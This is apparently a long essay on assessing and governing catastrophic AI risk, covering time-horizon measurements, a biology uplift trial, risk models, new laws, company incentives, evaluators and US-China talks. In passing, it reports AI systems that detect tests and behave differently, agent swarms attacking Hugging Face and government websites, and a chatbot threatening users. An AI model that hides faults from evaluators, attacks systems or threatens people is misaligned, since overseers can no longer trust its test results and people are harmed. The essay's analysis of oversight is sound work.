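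AI systems may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a model that shows fewer faults than the last one may be safer or may only be better at hiding them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes that assessors examine incidents inside the company as well as test scores, and ask whether the AI agents working there could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

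Critics doubt that even a well-measured time horizon is a good guide to what AI can do in the real world. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer scores every task automatically, that few tasks punish mistakes, and that none involves working with or against other agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in those companies' own research, and that the gap between this performance and the forecasts is widening. These are good reasons not to assume that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of anyone's job. They matter less for some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can often keep trying after many failures.

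### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A time horizon describes an AI system working alone. Governments also worry that a system might help people do dangerous things they could not otherwise do. The most direct test is to give the system to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

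The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

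The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, that interval covers rates with AI from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

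The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people in either group finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted rates of 12 and 27 per cent respectively. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Its null result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit, but better evidence against the large benefit the forecasters expected. If 27 per cent of the AI group had succeeded, about 21 people would have finished instead of four.

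Other results suggest that AI gave some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants kept human cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

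Results like these are hard to apply to company thresholds. Jackson and colleagues point out that some thresholds refer to "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon without giving a number. A reader who considers a 40 per cent improvement meaningful and one who expects a tenfold improvement could cite the same trial to support opposite decisions.

The trial came closer to real outcomes than any test of a model alone, but it left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Because a trial like this takes most of a year to run and report, developers will usually have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear. This one ended in August 2025,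 the paper appeared the following February, and by June METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a risk model would add

A time horizon and a laboratory trial each measure one part of a possible disaster. Analysts use quantitative risk modelling to try to connect the parts. They write down a chain of events that leads from an AI capability to a harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow.

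In a hypothetical case, 50 criminal groups each attack a certain kind of company twice a year. An attack has three steps, which succeed 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the time, so 2 per cent of attacks succeed. If each success costs $5 million, the 100 attacks do $10 million of damage in an average year. A new AI system then lets each group attack four times a year and raises the success rate of the hardest step to 20 per cent. There are now 200 attacks a year, 4 per cent of them succeed, and the expected damage rises to $40 million.

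A capability test could inform only part of that calculation. It might show that AI makes the third step easier, but it would not measure the number of attacks or the damage they cause, which depend on the criminals and their victims. The model makes the assumptions about these explicit, so others can challenge them. It also lets a company compare safeguards. Bringing the success rate of the third step back to 10 per cent would halve the damage, as would halving the number of attacks, so the company could choose whichever safeguard was cheaper.

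Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of building such models. In the first, analysts pick representative scenarios and use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how much a given score on an AI test should change each estimate. The analysts enter ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer repeatedly samples from those ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

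The second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each one. It is meant to estimate the chance that a threat crosses an agreed threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network can include defences as well as attacks, but its tables grow fast. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers responding to a new defence. Some developers of each approach also wrote the paper, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but they are open about these weaknesses.

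### Why reactor methods transfer poorly

Risk modelling for AI borrows from the Reactor Safety Study, but AI systems lack the three features of reactors that made that study possible.

Engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, although they underestimated fires. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of uses, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail. One proposed remedy is to work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and possible areas of harm, and to report the risk in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. This makes gaps less likely, but analysts can still assess only the dangers they think of.

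A reactor pump also fails at the same rate whether or not anyone has calculated it, whereas criminals switch to whichever method works and defenders fix the weakness that criminals used last. In the example above, if companies halved the success rate of the first step, the damage would fall from $40 million to $20 million, but it would rise again if the attackers found a way around the fix.

The third difference is speed. Engineers could use failure rates from years of experience because the equipment stayed much the same. AI developers change their systems within months, and each new system may alter several figures in the risk model at once. Most current AI risk models assume that their figures vary independently, which Jackson and colleagues say analysts can rarely justify. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each will succeed either 10 or 30 per cent of the time, depending on how capable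 the next AI system is. An analyst who treats the steps as independent uses the average, 20 per cent, for each and calculates an overall chance of 0.8 per cent. If the same ability decides all three, the overall chance is either 0.1 or 2.7 per cent, which averages 1.4 per cent. Reactor analysts made a similar mistake when they treated safety systems with a shared power supply as independent.

There is also no good record to check the models against. Databases of software weaknesses and attacks typically don't record whether AI played a part, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. The record may become less useful as more people use AI in ordinary work, because researchers will find fewer attacks carried out without AI to compare the others with. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring what AI adds may then require trials with recruited participants, like the one in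 the biology laboratory. Expert estimates can fill some gaps, but experts also need such evidence to make their estimates.

These problems are a stronger reason to doubt the total risk estimates than to abandon the modeling. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study trusted its account of which failures mattered most but distrusted its overall probabilities, and it makes sense to treat AI risk models the same way. A model can help a company decide which step in an attack to block, even if the model's estimate of yearly damage is wrong by a factor of ten. But such an estimate is too unreliable for a regulator to use in deciding whether a system is safe enough to release.

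### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require AI risk assessments before specialists agree on how to do them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to assess and reduce the large-scale dangers those models could create. Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet these requirements. Signatories agree to model systemic risks, meaning to work out how a harm could come about, and to estimate them. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

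California's Senate Bill 53 is more specific about the size of the harm. Jackson and colleagues summarise a catastrophic risk under this law as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, though the statute also counts serious injuries. Developers of the most advanced models have to set thresholds for such risks, assess their models against them, and publish the assessments and the precautions they take. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report serious safety incidents.

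California's limit is far lower than the definitions of catastrophe in the expert surveys, so a company can't use those surveys to show that it has complied. The California law also sets the size of the harm but not how likely it must be before a company has to act, so one developer could act on a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year and another could wait for 1 in 10. The asteroid agencies, by contrast, set a probability, a size and a period for each threshold. Under either law, one company might model a dozen attacks in detail while another ran a few standard tests and wrote a page of reasoning, and regulators would have no agreed standard for judging whether the second had done enough.

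## Making AI assessments trusted

Without an agreed standard, regulators depend heavily on what AI companies report about their own models. Some critics believe the companies overstate the danger to attract investors, gain influence or get favourable rules. Others believe companies and governments understate it so they can keep building. Both groups have some evidence, and they sometimes cite the same company's statements.

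### The accusations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported him. Two days after the essay, President Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also claimed that there was a conspiracy against the technology and that only China was happy about it.

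In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press asked analysts and former government evaluators what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they were calling for caution to please investors and to prepare for a change of political mood at the midterm elections. He also expected the largest companies to use safety as a reason to build a "moat" against smaller rivals. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, such as AI in weapons that already kill people.

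The best evidence for this charge is that the companies promised to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, and did not call for more oversight by the agency equipped to provide it. Conrad Stosz, who made this observation, used to lead that agency, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that companies submit voluntarily. He has a stake too, since he now works at Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI models. A company might make this proposal because it sincerely fears its product but distrusts the government, or because it wants credit for accepting oversight without losing control.

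Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Other critics accuse the same companies of minimising the danger. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, suspects that even the companies' warnings help them carry on, because the warnings use up political will that could have produced stronger action. If he is right, a company can describe a danger in alarming terms and still minimise it by proposing a remedy that is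 far too small.

Governments also have reasons to play down the risks of AI. AI has been a major driver of American economic growth, and share prices slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Trump feared that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, sided with him.

Trump had softened his position by November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he told CBS's *60 Minutes* the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the country far behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* noted that the Democrats had just won the midterm elections. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that technology outages had also caused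 him trouble and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He may have been responding to the election or the outages, and neither outlet quoted him naming a finding that had changed his mind. His two statements are therefore better evidence of his politics than of the size of the risk.

In an editorial that The Korea Times reprinted as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, Bloomberg's editorial board took a calmer view than the companies. The board wrote that there is no expert consensus that AI is likely to cause human extinction. It argued that the recent incidents came mostly from poor oversight and engineering, which companies can correct with known security practices.

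The editors are right that there is no consensus, but experts don't agree that the risk is negligible either. Their engineering argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island also began with ordinary faults and confused operators. The editors added that newer models often do better on safety tests, but this would be stronger evidence if models could not recognise when they were being tested.

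The editorial's recommendations were fairly strict. It urged Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially, to clarify who is liable when a model causes harm, and to pay for government testing. People who disagree about the size of the danger can evidently want many of the same inspections.

### Why a company's warning is hard to read

In his September posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to mock their business sense, but it is a good question. They may believe the danger is real, or they may expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

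If every AI developer had to pay $20 million a year for an audit, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might gain more from having fewer rivals than it spent on the audit, so its support for the requirement would not show whether it thought the audit was necessary.

A warning is more informative if a company would be unlikely to give it without a real danger. Suppose a company warns the public 90 per cent of the time when it has found a serious danger, and 60 per cent of the time when it has found none but hopes to gain from strict rules. Someone who thought the two situations equally likely should raise their probability of a serious danger only from 50 to 60 per cent after a warning. Now suppose the company would halt a profitable product 50 per cent of the time if it had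 found a serious danger, and 5 per cent of the time if it had found none. A halt should raise the probability from 50 to about 91 per cent.

OpenAI's decisions to pause training and withhold a model therefore deserve more weight than its speeches. But outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. It might delay a model because it is short of computing power, or because another accident just before a share sale would hurt it more than waiting.

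Anthropic conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That admission could deter investors, but investors can also sue a company that fails to warn them of a risk, so Anthropic's lawyers have reason to list even remote ones.

People can correct for an adviser's bias if they know its direction. But AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate risk, and the balance may change with a share sale, a lawsuit or an election. Nobody can know in advance how to correct for their bias, so it's more useful to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's sincerity.

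### Two scientific panels

Governments have set up two international panels to review that evidence. The older one came out of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It produces the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. The United Nations General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its *Preliminary Report* followed in July 2026.

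| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, across seven subjects from economics to child safety |
| Membership | More than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies | 40 experts from all five UN regions, appointed by the General Assembly |
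| Independence | The writers control the content, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat | Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN provides the secretariat |
| Main warning | Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave in use | Safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of capabilities |

The International AI Safety Report covers catastrophic risk in more depth. It reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which affects how far a regulator can trust a test score. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for the world, because nearly every country has a vote in the body that appoints it. Its wider remit may interest governments that worry more about jobs or schools than about loss of control over AI, but it also leaves less room for any one danger. Organisers of environmental assessments have faced the same conflict.

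Both panels warn that governments need evidence to act well but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share an important member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, and he and the journalist Maria Ressa issued the message that accompanied the UN panel's report.

The panels also depend on what others have published. Neither can require a company to hand over its internal test results, so if companies omit unfavorable results, the panels' reviews will be incomplete.

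Another weakness is the lack of American support. The United States declined to back the February report after backing the first edition. It also voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. So neither panel has the influence over the US government that the jointly sponsored ozone assessment had over European negotiators, although American companies build many of the most capable models.

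The UN panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects between its annual reports. The briefs may be more useful than the reports, because an AI model can be obsolete within months. The panel's next report will inform an intergovernmental meeting in New York in May 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company can examine evidence that no panel sees. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's research, is the best-known third-party evaluator. Amodei suggested in his essay that organisations like it should work inside AI companies, and several other chief executives endorsed the idea. But Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI, unlike aviation or finance, has no universal standards for safety testing. Stosz added that it was unclear what the companies meant by an "embedded"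 evaluator.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed an answer in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. The evaluators keep full editorial control.
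- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should also be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
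- Companies may not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and funding arrangements should assure evaluators that they won't lose their income for reaching them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions to protect customers' data.

The signatories disagree widely about the danger. Kokotajlo fears that AI could kill everyone, while Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Their agreement on how to inspect a company is a small example of a shared method. However, several signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain work and influence from the proposal. The hardest problem also remains open, because the conditions allow a company to choose and pay its evaluator. An evaluator could still soften a report in the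 hope of another contract, even if no payment depended on the result.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro described a different task for each:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
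- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults.

These agreements meet part of the letter's standard. They involve four organisations with different skills, and OpenAI promised public reports. OpenAI offered the organisations "some of the same" internal resources that its researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is less access than a senior employee has, because OpenAI can decide what an evaluator needs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish what it finds. Helping to debug a model is useful, but it makes Goodfire partly responsible for the product it examines. ITPro reported no terms on payment, editorial control or retaliation.

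The choice of Transluce is mildly encouraging. In September, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, and OpenAI still gave it access two months later.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Access is of little use if companies ignore the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to earlier evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks.

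For 154 of the 179 findings judged serious enough to call for a response (86 per cent), no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company was found. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Governments did little better, with some form of policy response following 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

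Companies may have fixed some of the faults counted in the 86 per cent without crediting the people who found them, perhaps to avoid advertising a weakness or admitting liability. If companies had quietly dealt with half of those 154 findings, they would have responded properly to about 57 per cent of the total. The 86 per cent figure also depends on what Casper and his colleagues considered proportionate, and Casper had signed the open letter two months earlier.

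Still, outsiders can't tell whether a company has quietly fixed a problem or done nothing, and trust depends on knowing which. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publicly responded to the Lewis group's criticisms of the Reactor Safety Study. The Belfer Center study compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended borrowing their formal procedures for responding to a finding and checking the repair. In a simple version, a company would have 60 days to say whether it accepted a finding and what it had changed, and the evaluator would then repeat the test.

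### Publishing evidence before checking claims

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' present safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra thinks most proposals for evaluators put the steps in the wrong order, because they assume that a company makes a safety claim and somebody else checks it.

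Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests, so an auditor who confirmed the scores would learn little about the danger. She therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding ways to test them. She then wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

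Nobody can check a company's statement that its monitoring is "adequate". But if the company reports that its monitors caught 47 of 50 planted attempts to copy secret files, readers can calculate that the true detection rate probably lies between about 83 and 99 per cent. They can also ask whether the planted attempts resembled what a capable model would do, and another company can repeat the experiment on its own system.

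Cotra expects companies to learn from one another through publication, because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private. Publication would also let scientists take part who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. It would expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, since outsiders could see how they reached their judgements. In the long run she wants technical standards for the whole industry, including companies in other countries, and she doubts anyone can write them without knowing what companies do now.

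The argument is persuasive for claims as vague as "adequate". It applies less to simple promises, such as a commitment to pause a training run, which an inspector could check now without a mature science of loss of control. Cotra accepts that work on checking such promises is valuable too.

Companies have reasonable objections to publishing everything. Details of a training method may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. A full account of how monitors work could help an intruder, or an AI system trained on the published text, evade them. A malicious reader can learn from a report which step in making a virus a model can help with. The Korea Times editorial called for confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, which would protect such details but leave the public relying on officials' judgement.

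Redaction can also change how certain a finding looks. Anthropic's public report on its research speed was more definite than the private version. Even METR, which tries to publish its evidence, described its methods in its Hugging Face report but withheld the prompts and code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. That reader could judge the reasoning but could not rerun the analysis.

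A partial solution is for an evaluator to publish the question, the number of trials, the success rate and the uncertainty, but withhold the steps that would help an attacker. A second evaluator with access to the full version could then state publicly whether the withheld parts change the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust someone, but on a narrower point.

### What governments can check

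Governments can examine secrets without publishing them, and they can compel companies to cooperate if the law allows it. The United States has made cooperation voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to models above a classified threshold before they release those models to selected "trusted partners".

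The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objected to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing a trusted partner.

Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners.

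The proposal would make the assessor independent of the companies, but not of the government. These centres depend on public contracts, many of them from a department that wants to use advanced AI. The government is also not neutral toward developers. The Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. If a secret test found another Anthropic model dangerous, outsiders could not tell whether the result was sound or political. Publishing the procedure and an overall result would help, even if the test questions stayed classified.

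The White House has also asked companies to supervise themselves. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to new internal controls, independent outside audits and more board oversight, and promised to meet regularly to establish standards.

The accord is voluntary, so a company can choose an undemanding auditor or stop cooperating without breaking the law. The Korea Times editorial still preferred it to the exemption from competition law that the industry had wanted, because companies would develop standards with the government watching. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited its commitments under it when announcing the four evaluators. Journalists and legislators can now ask the other signatories for the same, but refusing would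 damage only a company's reputation.

### American and Chinese plans to compare tests

Trump's main objection to guardrails was that China would not adopt any. That objection would be weaker if American officials knew how Chinese companies test their models, and Chinese officials have the same reason to ask how American companies test theirs. After Trump visited China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). They held the first one shortly before President Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

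At the September summit the governments agreed to continue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The Chinese account was less specific but affirmed that AI must remain under human control.

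Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ reported that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

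Bessent announced a more specific understanding the same day. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. None of these accounts of the November meeting mentions officials exchanging testing practices.

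The plans amount to what diplomats call confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a website on military affairs, stressed that they include no enforcement or verification. It cited some encouraging precedents from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks. But such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that an agreement on European security called for.

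AI tests are harder to share than a telephone line because a government that hands over its best test for cyberattacks also reveals which attacks it fears, and may help the other side build a better weapon. Washington tightened its controls on China's access to AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, so neither government had much reason to share its tests.

Governments could begin by running the same published test on the same openly available model and comparing the results, as the three asteroid centres did when their estimates for 2024 YR4 differed. If the scores did not match, officials could find out whether the cause was the number of attempts, the tools they gave the model or the way they graded its answers. This would reveal nothing about their own most advanced systems, and each side would better understand what the other meant when it called a model dangerous.

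## Acting before the method is finished

Governments take a long time to agree on how to test AI systems, while developers release new models within months. The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", and the UN panel describes it too. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Governments can wait, take precautions at once, or commit now to act if a particular finding appears.

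### What waiting costs

People who want to wait point out that a rule based on a wrong guess can block something valuable and still miss the real danger. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks, saying that the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several others who take this view. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor go further and consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from AI as capable as people, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

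The best argument for waiting is that better evidence may change the decision. In an invented example, a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 that might occur within the next ten years. Half the experts put the chance of the loss at 0.2 per cent and half at 5 per cent, and the government gives both estimates equal weight. A free study would settle which estimate is right.

Acting now costs 10 whichever estimate is right. That is worthwhile if the risk is 5 per cent, which makes the expected loss 50, but not if it is 0.2 per cent, which makes the expected loss 2. A government that waits for the study and follows its result will bear a cost of 2 or 10, which averages 6. But the disaster may happen before the study ends. This adds to the cost only if the higher estimate is right, because at the lower one the government would have accepted the risk anyway. If a share *s* of the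 risk falls before the study ends, waiting adds half of 50*s*, for a total of 6 + 25*s*. That is less than 10 only if *s* is below 16 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, waiting is better only if the study takes less than about 19 months.

A company that would have to pay for the precaution can change this answer just by persuading the government that the precaution costs more, without disputing any of the science.

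| Stated cost of the precaution | Largest share of the risk that can fall before the study ends | Longest study worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 7 months |
| 10 | 16% | 19 months |
| 20 | 36% | 43 months |

The company gains two years by doubling the stated cost, while a campaigner who halves it can rule out even an eight-month study.

The main problem with waiting is that it can go on indefinitely. Suppose the company promises the study's results in a year, which brings the cost of waiting to 8.5. When the year is over, the company asks for another. The government can't undo the wait so far, so one more year again looks cheaper than acting. The government could wait five years this way, making a sensible choice each time, and end up with an expected cost of 18.5, nearly twice the cost of acting at once. To prevent this, it can set a deadline at the start and decide then with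 whatever evidence it has.

### Precautions that can be undone

The case for precaution is that people can usually reverse a precaution but not a catastrophe. Suppose the precaution in the example costs 1 a year for ten years and the government can drop it at any time. Waiting for a two-year study costs 2 if the lower estimate is right and 18 if the higher one is, made up of 10 for the risk during the study and 8 for the remaining eight years of the precaution. The average is 10, the same as committing to the precaution for all ten years. The government could instead start the precaution now and review it when the study ends. It would pay 2 for the first two years, then either drop the precaution and accept a remaining expected loss of 1.6, or pay another 8 to keep it. The total averages 6.8, less than either alternative. Biologists followed roughly this course when they halted some gene-splicing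 experiments in 1974 and later relaxed their rules as results came in.

Some precautions are expensive to reverse. Most of the money for a sea wall is spent at the start, and a company that withdraws a product for two years may never win its customers back. Precautions can also cause harm, as the American vaccination campaign of 1976 did.

People can imagine far more disasters than any government could guard against. A rule that only requires caution when the possible harm is very large gives no way to choose among them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the precautionary principle for AI and think policymakers should avoid making commitments based on speculative estimates. But a government that does nothing also relies on an estimate, because it assumes the risk is too small to justify acting.

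### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the faults but never published a report explaining them. Companies also have a reason not to investigate. Lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down hazards, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. A good safety record can give false comfort. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it.

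People have also called for more evidence as a way to delay action. Casper and colleagues compare a 2024 letter against the California bill with a 1965 statement to Congress, in which a cancer doctor opposed acting on tobacco without firmer evidence. The similar wording suggests a similar motive but doesn't prove one. The tobacco companies were hiding evidence they already had, whereas nobody yet has good evidence about many of the gravest AI risks.

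Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including legal protection for whistleblowers and requirements that developers register their most advanced systems, commission independent risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down and report serious incidents.

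One objection is that the information might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are less convincing when they call the burden of unnecessary registration negligible compared with the full range of AI's dangers. That burden should be compared only with the part of those dangers that registration would remove.

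Casper and colleagues' targets included a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, which held that far-reaching policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They found its proposals vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group made more specific proposals and listed their business interests. They argued that governments should use policy to produce the evidence they need. In their view, governments should encourage companies to test models before release, and companies should disclose whether they paid the testers and how much access the testers had. The group also wanted governments to require more public information about safety practices and to collect reports of harm after release.

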